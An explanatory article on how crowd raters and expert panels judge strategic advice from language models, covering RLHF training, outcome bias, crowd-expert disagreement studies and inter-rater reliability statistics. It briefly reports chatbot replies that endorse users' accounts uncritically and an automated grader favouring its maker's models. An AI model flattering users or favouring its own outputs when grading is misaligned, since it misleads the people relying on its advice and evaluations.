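# Expert panels and crowd raters as judges of strategic advice from language models

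## What is being judged when people rate strategic advice?

Strategic advice recommends what to do about a consequential choice that is hard to reverse, is made under uncertainty, and has results that appear late or never. Managers and founders have long bought such advice from consultants, and now they also ask language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The companies that build these models train and test them partly on people's ratings of their answers. The raters can be hundreds of online workers or a few specialists in the subject, and the two groups may look for different things in an answer.

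Suppose a furniture maker with fourteen employees is losing orders to a cheaper rival, and the owner asks a model whether to cut prices or move upmarket. One possible answer recommends without reservation that the firm move upmarket and relaunch as a premium brand within the year, on the grounds that competing on price is a race to the bottom and customers pay for craftsmanship. This answer is well organised and reads smoothly. Another answer starts from the owner's own figures. The firm keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales after materials and labour. A 10% price cut would leave it 20 cents on a 90-cent sale, so it would have to sell 50% more to earn what it earns now. The answer therefore leans against the cut, but it gives a premium line only about a 55% chance of paying for itself within two years and suggests offering one premium piece to existing customers first.

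The two answers differ in assertiveness, which is how certain an answer sounds, regardless of its accuracy. The second is a hedged answer, meaning that it states its uncertainty, here as a probability. Someone who reads both and marks one as better produces a preference label. A lay rater is someone with no training or professional experience in the subject. A crowd is a large number of raters, usually recruited online, whose judgments the developer pools. Its members are often lay raters, but a former sales director could also sign up. An expert panel is a small group that the developer picks for training or experience in the subject, in this case perhaps pricing consultants and people who have run furniture companies.

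Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, put seven common business tensions to ChatGPT, Claude and other models. The models mostly favoured differentiation (standing apart from rivals) over commoditization (selling a standard product on price), whatever company the researchers described. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, the test covered seven models and 15,000 simulations, and the preference often persisted when the researchers reworded the question or asked for pros and cons. The researchers had reasoned that models would vary their choices if they attended to the details of each case. The results do not prove that differentiation is wrong for any given firm, but a rater who sees one answer to one firm cannot notice that nearly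 every other firm gets the same one.

### Advice without an answer key

Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, describe strategic decisions as choices among long-term courses of action that can determine how a firm performs. They say these choices are hard because the stakes are high, the situation is complex and ambiguous, and feedback is late and noisy. The furniture maker has all of these problems. Its owner does not know the rival's costs or how many customers would pay more for a better table. A relaunch takes a year and money the firm cannot recover. If sales have risen two years later, the cause may be the new brand, a housing boom or the rival's bankruptcy. And because the firm can follow only one of the two courses, nobody will see what the other would have produced.

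A rater can check arithmetic by redoing the sum, or code by running the program, and developers can often do without the rater. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training with ratings, that developers can create preference data for mathematics automatically by pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one. Lambert's example of the opposite extreme is a choice between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, where it is hard to say what would make either one correct.

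Strategic advice fits neither case, because one course may well leave the furniture maker better off than the other, but no rater can look up which. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that a 10% price cut would require 50% more sales, but the 55% and the recommendation itself can't be confirmed that way. A preference label covers the whole answer at once.

### How ratings become training

Developers call the standard method reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert takes its canonical form from InstructGPT, a model that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They first had contractors write good answers by hand, then trained a model to imitate those answers, and used preferences only after that. Later developers have varied this sequence, but it still shows how the parts connect.

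1. The developer collects requests and has the model write several answers to each. OpenAI took its requests from customers and from its own contractors, and showed raters between four and nine answers at a time.
2. Raters read the answers and rank them, following the developer's written instructions. OpenAI used about 40 contractors, whom it found through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI and put through a screening test.
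3. The developer trains a reward model on the resulting preference labels. This is a second model, which takes in a request and an answer and returns one number, higher for answers that the raters would probably prefer.
4. The language model answers a fresh batch of requests, the reward model scores the answers, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. No person needs to read anything at this stage.
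5. Raters compare the new model's answers with those of other models. The developer can then collect more labels and go round again.

The choice of rater matters most directly when people rank the answers, and again when they test the finished model. The reward model applies the raters' preferences to requests that no rater has seen, so a few hundred labels favouring confident advice to furniture makers could shape the advice a model gives to dentists. If the same kind of person ranks the answers and tests the model, the testers will tend to favour whatever the training labels rewarded.

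Each label also contains very little information. Some early projects let raters mark how strongly they preferred an answer on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that the developers still reduced this to better or worse before training the reward model. The preferred answer need not be correct, only better than the alternatives on the screen, so choosing the hedged answer doesn't mean the rater thinks the furniture maker should follow it.

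In a section headed "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their model reflected the preferences of their labelers, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and their own, since they wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a chat room. The labelers could not see the circumstances behind a request. To save money, the researchers had only one contractor judge most of the comparisons. When several judged the same pair, they agreed about 73% of the time, compared with roughly half expected by chance. Early in the project, the researchers also asked labelers whether an answer was potentially harmful, but they dropped the question because it called for too much speculation about how people would use the answer. Judging strategic advice calls for similar speculation, because whether the advice is good for a firm depends on what happens after the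 firm acts on it.

It is hard to say exactly who does this work now. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes labelers as typically crowdsourced workers and reports 63% agreement among Anthropic's annotators. Lambert, in a version of the textbook dated September 2026, writes that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models. Companies also collect choices from users during ordinary chats and have other AI models label some of the data, but outsiders do not know the proportions. "Professional" here means that the raters label for a living, not that they know anything about pricing furniture.

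### Good decisions that turn out badly

Decision quality is how good a choice was given what the decision maker could have known at the time. The outcome is what happened afterwards, such as profit, funds raised or survival. Suppose the furniture maker can launch a premium line with a 70% chance of gaining $50,000 and a 30% chance of losing the same amount, and that it could absorb the loss. On average the launch is worth $20,000. The owner goes ahead and the line fails. The failure doesn't make the decision a poor one, because a bet like this fails three times in ten. The decision analyst Ward Edwards thought this point elementary. He wrote that "A decision is therefore a bet" and that its merit depends on the stakes and the odds.

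Baron and Hershey (1988) open *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* with Edwards's remark and test whether people outside the profession follow it. In one experiment, 40 people rated the thinking behind simple gambles on a scale from -30 to 30. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. The raters knew that a fair roulette wheel determined the result and that the man had no information they lacked. They rated his decision to gamble 7.5 on average when he won and -6.5 when he lost. The gamble's result affected ratings even when he turned it down. Raters scored the choice of the safe $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and at 9.3 if it would have paid out.

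Outcome bias is letting the result of a decision change one's verdict on it when the result adds nothing relevant to judging the decision. People can show this bias even when they reject it in principle. In one experiment with medical decisions, Baron and Hershey asked the last eight participants whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven had rated successful decisions higher. Four of the eight showed the bias in their ratings even though they believed they had ignored the outcome.

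These were small groups, many of them students. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated one of the medical cases with 692 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online labour market of the kind that supplies crowd raters. Each participant read about a heart operation with an 8% risk of death and learned either that it had succeeded or that it had failed. On a scale from -3 to 3, they rated the decision to operate 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Unlike the earlier students, most of these participants thought it right to take the outcome into account, and the only 44 who said it was not showed the bias as well. An operation differs from a pricing strategy, but the structure is the same, with known odds, one choice and one result. Raters avoid the bias if they label a model's advice before anyone acts on it, but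 it returns whenever a company grades old advice in the light of what followed.

Outcomes are still some evidence of how good a decision was. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result can properly lower one's opinion of a decision when the decision maker may have known things that the judge does not, and that people can learn something about the odds from results when similar decisions recur. If one adviser's recommendations succeed 70% of the time and another's succeed 50% of the time, they will get the same result half the time after one recommendation each, and in 15% of cases the weaker adviser will succeed while the stronger one fails. After a hundred recommendations each, the weaker adviser has only about one chance in 500 of matching or beating the stronger. This assumes that the decisions are equally hard and their outcomes are independent. If a hundred firms all moved upmarket just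 before a recession, their results would be closer to one observation than to a hundred, because the recession would affect them all.

### Raters who agree and are wrong

A company without outcome data will often check its ratings by measuring whether the raters agree. Agreement is a test of reliability, which is how consistently raters score the same item, whether or not they are right. Validity is how closely the ratings follow what they are supposed to measure, which here is decision quality. For example, five raters might compare a confident answer, "move upmarket", with a hedged one for each of twenty small firms, and all choose the confident answer every time. Their reliability would be perfect, but if the accounts of twelve of those firms showed too little cash to survive a relaunch, the raters would be wrong about those twelve.

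Adding more raters of the same sort would not remove an error they all share. Pooling many judgments cancels much of the error when people err independently, which is the main argument for using a crowd. Some reliability is still necessary, since random ratings don't measure anything. Statistics can separate real agreement from the agreement expected by chance, but even high agreement does not show what the raters are agreeing about.

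In the InstructGPT study, Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of labelers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6%. So the labels captured something the labelers had in common, not merely personal quirks. The figures don't show whether that was good judgment or a shared liking for a certain kind of answer.

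Expert ratings are open to the same doubt. Suppose a pricing consultant prefers the hedged answer to the furniture maker's question. If the consultant redid the margin calculation and knows from experience how often small firms run out of cash halfway through a relaunch, the label measures decision quality better than a lay rater's would. But the consultant may have been trained to like break-even calculations and stated probabilities so much that the same answer would have won even with the wrong numbers. In that case, the label reflects the shared taste of consultants instead of that of online workers.

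Under both accounts, experts will disagree with the crowd and may agree well among themselves, so neither finding can show which account is right. Testing that requires comparing the ratings with something independent of the raters, such as results over many similar decisions or flaws known in advance to be in the answers. Few researchers have asked lay and expert raters to judge the same strategic advice from a model, so most of the usable evidence comes from related studies where people judged business plans, new ventures or other high-stakes advice.

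## How far do lay and expert raters disagree about the same advice?

The closest business evidence comes from *Can the Crowd Substitute Experts in Evaluation of Creative Ideas?* (Goerzen and Kundisch, 2016), which compared expert and online crowd scores for eighty business models that students had produced in a classroom experiment. Each model described a new venture selling perfume and was laid out as a Business Model Canvas, which has nine boxes for elements such as key activities, key resources and cost structure. Raters have to work out whether the boxes fit together. For instance, a plan to post free samples to every household in the country needs to include the postage in its cost structure.

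Goerzen and Kundisch concluded that the anonymous crowd could not evaluate the business models as well as the experts. *Essays on Crowd-based Idea Evaluation*, Goerzen's 2019 dissertation (published under the spelling Görzen), adds that the two groups differed in their average scores and in how they rated the plans relative to one another. The second difference matters more here, because if the crowd had only been more generous, the same plans would still have come out on top. Crowd members with more experience were no closer to the experts.

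Görzen's later experiment, *Can Experience be Trusted?*, gives some idea of the size of the gap. It again used eighty perfume business models. Görzen paid workers on Crowdflower 50 cents to rate ten of them for creativity, novelty and usefulness on a seven-point scale, and twenty people rated each set of ten. Two experts provided the benchmark ratings, one from a university entrepreneurship centre and one a senior in-house consultant at a large company. Workers who first saw the average score from an earlier round gave ratings that differed from the experts' by 1.33 points on average. The gap was 1.58 points for workers who first saw a random number.

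Those gaps are for single raters, and averaging twenty raters' scores would cancel part of the error. But when workers saw no earlier score, the crowd's average for a plan was typically between 4.2 and 5.0, so small differences decided which plans ranked highest. Two experts are also a weak benchmark, and Görzen had no sales figures to check their ratings against. Long practice at paid rating evidently doesn't give workers knowledge of business models. Among workers who were at least two points away from the experts, those with a year or more on the platform felt slightly more confident in their ratings than newer members (5.18 against 5.00 out of 7).

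Görzen's dissertation also reviews eleven earlier comparisons of crowds and experts, with mixed results. Some of the better matches came from crowds who knew the subject or would be customers for the product. Experienced employees at a maker of medical equipment shared seven of their twelve top picks with the company's executives. Technically skilled phone users ranked ideas for telecoms services much as experts did, while less skilled users did not. Online consumers did well with household products, as did backers with theatre projects. But employees in another company disagreed with their senior managers, so familiarity with the subject does not ensure agreement. Two of the studies also found that crowds were better at eliminating the worst ideas than at identifying the best. If the same is true of advice, lay raters will be least useful for comparing two reasonably good answers.

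### Proposals that need specialised knowledge

*Idea Evaluation for Solutions to Specialized Problems* (Gimpel, Laubacher and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a crowd does worse as the subject becomes more specialised. The researchers used 104 proposals from four contests on MIT Climate CoLab, a website where people submit ideas for dealing with climate change. A proposal typically describes an action, its expected impact and the investment it needs, so it is fairly similar to strategic advice. Juries, usually of two to five policymakers, business people, investors or scientists, had already decided which proposals should advance to the next round.

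The researchers then recruited 200 workers on Mechanical Turk and removed 57 for failed attention checks, implausibly fast answers or similar problems. The remaining 143 each rated six proposals, so each proposal received about eight ratings. The workers used the jury's four-point scales for novelty, feasibility, impact and presentation, and for whether the proposal should advance. The researchers counted an average of 2.5 or more on the last scale as a yes.

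The researchers measured agreement by balanced accuracy. This is the average of the share of the jury's acceptances that the crowd also accepted and the share of the jury's rejections that it also rejected. A crowd that accepts everything scores 50%, because it matches all of the jury's acceptances and none of its rejections. The table gives the results by contest, with counts calculated from the published percentages. For the last two columns, the researchers ignored the cut-off and accepted the crowd's highest-scoring proposals, taking as many as the jury had accepted.

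| Contest, from least to most specialised | Accepted by jury, of 26 | Accepted by crowd, of 26 | Balanced accuracy | Jury's picks among the crowd's top scorers | Balanced accuracy using top scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes and behaviour | 14 | 19 | 79% | 11 of 14 | 77% |
| Adaptation | 9 | 24 | 56% | 5 of 9 | 66% |
| Land use | 13 | 26 | 50% | 7 of 13 | 54% |
| Energy supply | 11 | 26 | 50% | 7 of 11 | 69% |

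In the two most specialised contests the crowd said yes to every proposal, so part of its disagreement with the jury was leniency. In the energy contest the match improved considerably when the researchers looked only at how the proposals ranked, but it was still not close. Across the four contests, the crowd's top scorers included 30 of the jury's 47 picks, compared with about 22 expected by chance. With only 26 proposals per contest, the improvement from using rankings was not statistically significant in any of them.

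In two contests, the workers also ranked their six proposals directly from best to worst. This format is the most like a preference label, but the workers and experts still disagreed. Balanced accuracy was 49% in the adaptation contest, no better than chance, and 62% in the land use contest.

Gimpel and colleagues also estimated how much each criterion affected the odds of a yes. For the crowd, one extra point for presentation multiplied the odds by 4.8, while a point for novelty, feasibility or impact multiplied them by about 1.7. For the juries, the multiplier was 4.2 for presentation and between 2.6 and 3.5 for the other criteria. The crowd's multiplier for presentation was higher in more specialised contests, rising from 3.9 in the contest on attitudes to 11.5 in the one on energy, while the juries' stayed between 3.0 and 3.7.

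The researchers gave the same task to GPT-3.5, a language model several generations old. It also accepted all 104 proposals when judged against the cut-off. When they used its ranking of the proposals instead, its balanced accuracy was between 69% and about 80%, with no clear decline in the specialised contests. These figures measure only how closely its judgements matched a jury's. Nobody checked which proposals would have worked. The juries were also making real decisions, while the workers earned $3.60 for about 25 minutes.

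### Which disagreements change a preference label?

A lenient rater and a rater who puts presentation first both disagree with the jury, but they affect a model's training differently. To see why, suppose that the furniture maker would run out of cash before its new line sold if it relaunched as a premium brand, as the confident answer recommends. A consultant scores each of the two answers out of ten for clarity and for soundness, with soundness counting for three quarters of the total. Three lay raters, Ana, Ben and Chloe, judge the same answers. All the scores are invented.

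| Rater | Confident answer: clarity, soundness | Hedged answer: clarity, soundness | Weight on soundness | Totals: confident, hedged | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant | 9, 3 | 5, 7 | 75% | 4.5, 6.5 | Hedged |
| Ana, who adds two points to every total | 9, 3 | 5, 7 | 75% | 6.5, 8.5 | Hedged |
| Ben, who cares most about clarity | 9, 3 | 5, 7 | 25% | 7.5, 5.5 | Confident |
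| Chloe, who misses the cash problem | 9, 8 | 5, 7 | 75% | 8.25, 6.5 | Confident |

Ana's scale is shifted upward. Her totals are further from the consultant's than Chloe's total for the hedged answer is, but her preference label matches the consultant's because the label records only which answer she thought better. Her generosity would matter if she gave both answers the maximum of ten, or if a developer kept every answer above a fixed score. The climate crowd's universal yes would have caused trouble with such a cutoff.

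Ben weighs the same criteria differently. He sees the cash problem and still prefers the confident answer. He may be wrong, but clarity has some value to an owner who has to explain the plan to fourteen employees, and there is no way to calculate exactly how much.

Chloe wants what the consultant wants but has missed the cash problem. If someone pointed it out, she would switch to the hedged answer, while Ben would not. A developer could correct some of Chloe's labels with a checklist or a note about the firm's accounts. To change Ben's, the developer would have to decide that the consultant's priorities are better than his. The expert can also miss something. A regular customer of the workshop may know that people buy there for quick delivery, which a premium relaunch would end.

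Real raters are harder to sort into these types. Someone who can't tell whether a power grid proposal is feasible may judge it by its presentation because they have nothing else to go on. Their scores would look like Ben's, but the cause would be closer to Chloe's. This may be why presentation counted for so much in the energy contest, but we can't confirm this from the crowd's scores alone.

### Replies to people in distress

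People wrote all the perfume plans and climate proposals. None of these studies ran the direct test, which would have lay and expert raters judge the same business recommendation from a language model. The closest comparisons that use conversations like those people have with chatbots are about personal troubles.

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, sampled 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. Raters answered 21 questions in all, such as how far the reply validated the other person's emotions or offered practical advice. The experts were three of the paper's authors: two senior communications professors and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. The crowd scores for each conversation came from one to eleven online workers.

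The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalises large differences more than small ones. A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa between the crowd and the experts ranged from 0.1 to 0.63, with a median of 0.33, although the paper's breakdown by question includes one value of 0.70. The median between pairs of experts was 0.58. The crowd gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 components.

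That generosity makes the kappa hard to interpret. Suppose the experts give half the replies a 2 and the other half a 3, while the crowd gives those same halves a 3 and a 4. The groups agree completely about which replies are better, but weighted kappa is only 0.33 because every score differs by a point. A shifted scale like Ana's can therefore produce a low kappa by itself, without changing any preference labels.

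In this case the groups also disagreed about what the replies did. For 48% of the replies that experts judged dismissive in one set of conversations, at least one crowd member thought the reply validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. For example, one supporter wrote that "we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone has. One of four crowd members agreed, while the others variously thought it validated emotions, encouraged the person to say more or showed understanding.

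The gap also depended on the question. Crowd and experts had a kappa of 0.56 on whether a reply was relevant, about the same as between pairs of experts. They had a kappa of 0.34 on how much practical advice the reply gave, compared with 0.69 to 0.81 between pairs of experts. That question is about the amount of advice, which a reader can see in the text. The raters were not asked whether the advice was good, which is presumably harder to judge.

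One possible reason, according to Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, is that lay raters gave the supporters credit for meaning well, while the experts looked at what they had written. That would be a difference in weights, like Ben's. Some of the people who had described their troubles also rated how the replies made them feel. On six components, the crowd's scores were closer to these ratings than the experts' were, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. The researchers warn that both groups may simply have been polite. Still, if the aim is for someone to feel understood, that person's view is hard to overrule. The furniture maker's view of whether a relaunch will pay has no such authority, so the crowd's advantage may not extend to strategy.

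For *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. The model answered each post once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other language models then scored the replies for soothing (comforting the person), reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing (which mostly meant agreeing with the person's account of what had happened and who was to blame).

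The friend and the therapist were both more soothing than the default, but the friend endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist did the opposite. In business advice, endorsing would mean accepting the furniture maker's belief that a cheaper rival is taking the orders, without asking whether the lost customers went to that rival.

Chi and colleagues next showed 90 of the replies to 94 American adults, with about three people rating each one. Two annotators from a university counselling programme independently marked 60 of the same replies. When both annotators found a particular endorsing behaviour in a reply, a majority of the lay raters found it in only 18 of 30 cases (60%), even though their questionnaire asked about it. When both annotators ruled out endorsement, the lay majority agreed in 86% of cases. The lay majority also found 86% of the soothing that the annotators had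 found.

This looks like Chloe's problem, but with only 30 cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The annotators also found endorsement difficult, with a kappa of 0.40 between them, compared with 0.80 for soothing. Some lay raters may have noticed the agreement and thought it too mild to count.

Lay raters found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful. On a scale from 0 to 4, they scored the friend's replies 2.87 and the therapist's 2.78, which the researchers' test treated as equivalent. Such ratings would give a developer almost no information about endorsement, so a model trained on them could come to endorse more or less often without the ratings revealing the change. But the similar scores are weaker evidence than the missed cases that lay raters fail to notice endorsement. The friend accepted the person's explanation of events only 13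 percentage points more often than the therapist did, so even raters who noticed every instance might have given similar averages.

Although the title refers to users, the lay raters judged replies to other people's posts. Chi and colleagues asked the trained annotators what the replies contained, not which ones they preferred. An annotator who spots endorsement may think it appropriate, for example when someone has been treated unfairly. The lay raters' failure to see endorsement therefore does not by itself show that the two groups disagree about which reply is better.

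### Professionals who preferred the model

Experts do not always give language models low ratings. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; led by a different Kumar) used 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post, the researchers collected the comment with the most votes, another highly placed comment, and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. They then had 161 people from the research platform Prolific judge the replies without knowing where they came from.

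The researchers call these raters experts, but add that they "may not technically be". To qualify, people had to say that they worked as a teacher, in human resources, as a recruitment or career coach, or in a similar job such as therapist, nutritionist or personal trainer. They earned $8 an hour as raters. Their regular jobs involve giving advice, and some may know a great deal about motivation, but a human resources manager is not an expert on self-discipline in the way that a pricing consultant is an expert on pricing.

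The raters scored each reply on six questions, including whether it was likely to be effective and whether it suited the person's circumstances, and then ranked the four replies. Both models beat the most popular Reddit comment on all six questions and in the rankings. When the researchers asked which reply would bring the most benefit over several months, the models' lead over the Reddit comments grew. Raters recognised the models' replies as AI far more often than they suspected the human replies of being AI, but still ranked the models' replies higher.

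Length may account for some of the preference. For the 25 posts the team reused in a second study, GPT-4o's replies averaged 191 words and the top Reddit comments averaged 113. A language model revised the Reddit comments in two ways for that study. In one version it found and filled gaps, which raised the average to 317 words. In the other it made the changes the first group of raters had asked for, and the comments stayed at about 120 words. Then 49 new raters with the same kinds of job ranked these alongside two revised versions of GPT-4o's reply. They ranked the long revisions of the Reddit comments first overall and the revisions based on the earlier raters' requests last.

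No lay group rated the replies in the same way as the professionals, so the study cannot show whether working in advice-giving changed anyone's preferences. The closest thing to a lay judgment is the Reddit vote, which put the human comments in the same order as the professionals did. On all six questions, the professionals gave the comment with the most votes a higher average score than the one ranked below it.

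## How closely do experts agree with one another?

An expert panel is a useful standard only if another panel of similar experts would reach much the same verdict. If pricing consultants split evenly over which of the furniture maker's two answers is better, a lay rater's disagreement with one consultant is little evidence that the rater judged badly. The experts in the earlier comparisons did not always agree. For example, the two counselling annotators who looked for endorsement in a chatbot's replies agreed with a kappa of only 0.40.

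The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same rating. With three or more raters, researchers usually average over every pair. But raters who guess between two ratings also agree about half the time, and more often when one rating is much more common than the other. If two consultants screen advice for anything illegal and each flags 10% of the answers at random, they will both pass 81% of the answers and both flag 1%, so they will agree on 82%.

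Kappa removes this chance agreement:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two consultants agreed on 91% of the answers, their kappa would be 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

### Choosing between two research reports

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, collected expert preferences between pairs of long reports that resemble a consultant's briefing. AI systems wrote both reports in each pair in response to the same research request, after searching the web. The most common topics were law, business, science and health. The 16 experts each had at least a master's degree and had shown in an interview that they could read long analytical texts critically. The researchers rotated requests among them and let them skip pairs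 outside their expertise. The experts were therefore closer to skilled general readers than to the specialists who would judge a pricing decision.

Three experts read each of 5,651 pairs of reports without knowing which system wrote which report, and each had to choose one. Any two experts made the same choice 71.4% of the time. Because the reports in each pair appeared in random order, two experts who guessed would have agreed half the time. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a kappa of (0.714 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.428. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest.

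Experts agreed with one another more on law and regulation (kappa 0.503) than on daily life (0.371) or the arts (0.348). These values correspond to raw agreement of about 75%, 69% and 67%, so even on law and regulation, two experts disagreed on about one pair in four.

The contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT agreed at almost the same rate, about 73%. These experts may still have been more consistent than the contractors, because their choice was harder. Lv and colleagues had discarded reports with obvious errors and kept only the two best for each request.

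On the other hand, Lv and colleagues took several steps that probably raised agreement. Before starting, each expert had to match the researchers' choices on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs. The researchers retrained anyone who later fell below that level and reviewed batches of work with a kappa under 0.4. For difficult cases, they told the experts to give priority to how well the report answered the request, then to usefulness, completeness and coherence.

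### Comparing finished work

The graders in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a large OpenAI evaluation, were closer to being specialists. The study compared AI models with professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. People with an average of 14 years in the occupation wrote the tasks from their own work, and each task came with a finished product such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. The graders were other experts from the same occupations.

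For 220 of the tasks, graders read the request and any reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The researchers removed the models' names from the files but didn't change the content, so the blinding was imperfect. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally named itself. Graders who recognised a model could have agreed because they shared an opinion of it.

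Patwardhan and colleagues report 71% agreement between experts (70.8% before rounding), which looks identical to the figure for the research reports. But GDPval's graders could declare a tie. The researchers scored a verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. They then calculated agreement between two graders as:

agreement = 1 − |first score − second score|

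A pair of graders scores 1 if their verdicts match, 0.5 if only one of them declares a tie, and 0 if they pick different winners.

If two experts agree on 71% of 100 forced choices, they contradict each other on the other 29. Under GDPval's rule, they could also score 71% by agreeing on 50 comparisons, contradicting each other on only 8, and having just one of them declare a tie on the remaining 42.

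The GDPval figure of 70.8% also includes agreement by chance. Patwardhan and colleagues consider kappa less directly applicable because their scores have three ordered levels. Weighted kappa can handle such scores, and the researchers who studied replies to people in distress used it. If graders never declared ties and favoured each side equally often, 70.8% would correspond to a kappa of 0.42. If wins, ties and losses were equally common, kappa would be 0.34.

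Chance agreement matters most for the weaker models. GPT-4o's work beat the human's only 12.5% of the time. If all its other results were losses, two graders who each gave it one win in eight at random would agree 78% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts agreed most about the least capable models, and explained that these models' work was easier to tell apart from a professional's and less likely to win. Some of that extra agreement may be due to chance, which kappa would correct for.

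The researchers also asked other experts to re-rate work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's. In about 23% of these second ratings, the expert preferred GPT-5's work. If a developer had used the original verdicts as preference labels, a different expert would have reversed a fair number of them.

OpenAI also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to compare work as the experts did. It agreed with individual experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than they agreed with one another. The gap was wider when it judged work from OpenAI's more capable models, and the researchers cite other evidence that models favour their own answers.

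GDPval's tasks specify what the client wants, and a grader can check many of the calculations against the files. No file shows how many of the furniture maker's customers would pay more for a better table, so experts could easily agree less about the consultant's recommendation than about a finished spreadsheet.

### What does averaging several experts do?

For scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

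ICC = variance between items / total variance

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The total variance in scores includes real differences between the items, differences in how strict the raters are, and everything else that makes raters' scores differ.

Suppose many consultants score a set of strategy memos out of ten. The memos' average scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, so the variance between memos is 1. Different consultants' scores for the same memo have a standard deviation of 2 points, which adds a variance of 4. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is therefore 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.20, which means that differences between memos account for a fifth of the variance in individual scores.

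Averaging the scores of 16 consultants leaves the differences between memos as they were but divides the other variance by 16, from 4 to 0.25. The ICC of the average is 1 / 1.25, or 0.80. The Spearman-Brown formula generalises this to any number of raters, k:

ICC of the average = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

| ICC of one rater | Average of 3 | Average of 5 | Average of 9 | Average of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
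| 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

This arithmetic favors crowds because lay raters are cheaper than experts. If each judgment takes over an hour, as in GDPval, 16 judgments on one set of answers would take about two working days of expert time. The formula also assumes that raters' errors are independent, so it overstates the benefit of adding consultants who all learned the same pricing method from the same textbook.

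The two kinds of ICC can look very different for the same panel of experts. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026), 15 counselling experts, 11 of them with at least ten years of experience, rated 18 conversations in Japanese. One AI model played the counsellor and another played a client with a problem at work. The experts scored the counsellor from 1 to 5 on empathy, partnership with the client, overall quality and two skills from motivational interviewing, a method of helping people find their own reasons to change.

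On four of the five scales, the ICC was between 0.20 and 0.26 for a single counsellor's scores and between 0.79 and 0.84 for the counsellors' average. Most of the variation in any one counsellor's scores therefore did not reflect real differences between the conversations. Readers who saw only the figures for the average would wrongly conclude that the counsellors largely agreed.

Even the averaged ICCs probably overstate the reliability of the ratings that Kiuchi and colleagues used. They match what the Spearman-Brown formula predicts for 15 raters, but only eight to ten experts rated each conversation. With nine raters, the formula gives 0.69 to 0.76. Kiuchi and colleagues call their averaged ICCs descriptive because the number of raters varied and different experts judged different clients. The ICCs summarise a table of ratings with many gaps and do not directly measure the reliability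 of each conversation's average rating.

Kiuchi and colleagues did not train the panel to score alike. In earlier studies of this kind of rating, raters trained for about 40 hours and still reached only fair agreement on some scales.

The fifth scale, which measured how well the counsellor softened the client's arguments against changing, had an ICC of 0.03 for one expert and 0.30 for the experts' average. The simulated clients rarely resisted, so the experts had little to judge. Consultants would have the same difficulty scoring how well a model handles the risk of bankruptcy in advice to firms with plenty of cash. A low ICC can mean that the raters are inconsistent or that the items hardly differ.

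### Why do business benchmarks report higher figures?

*EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on cases like those consulting firms use in job interviews. The model learns of a client's problem, questions an interviewer (also a language model) to get the facts, and recommends what the client should do. This task is closer to strategic advice than counselling is. To check their automated judge, the researchers had three people score 500 transcripts on structure, quantitative reasoning, business sense and communication. The ICC ranged from 0.78 for quantitative reasoning to 0.89 for the overall score.

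Those values are for the average of the three raters. The Spearman-Brown formula gives about 0.54 to 0.73 for a single rater. This is still much higher than among the counsellors, but it doesn't show that consultants agree about strategy, because Yang and colleagues describe the raters only as human evaluators and don't report their business backgrounds.

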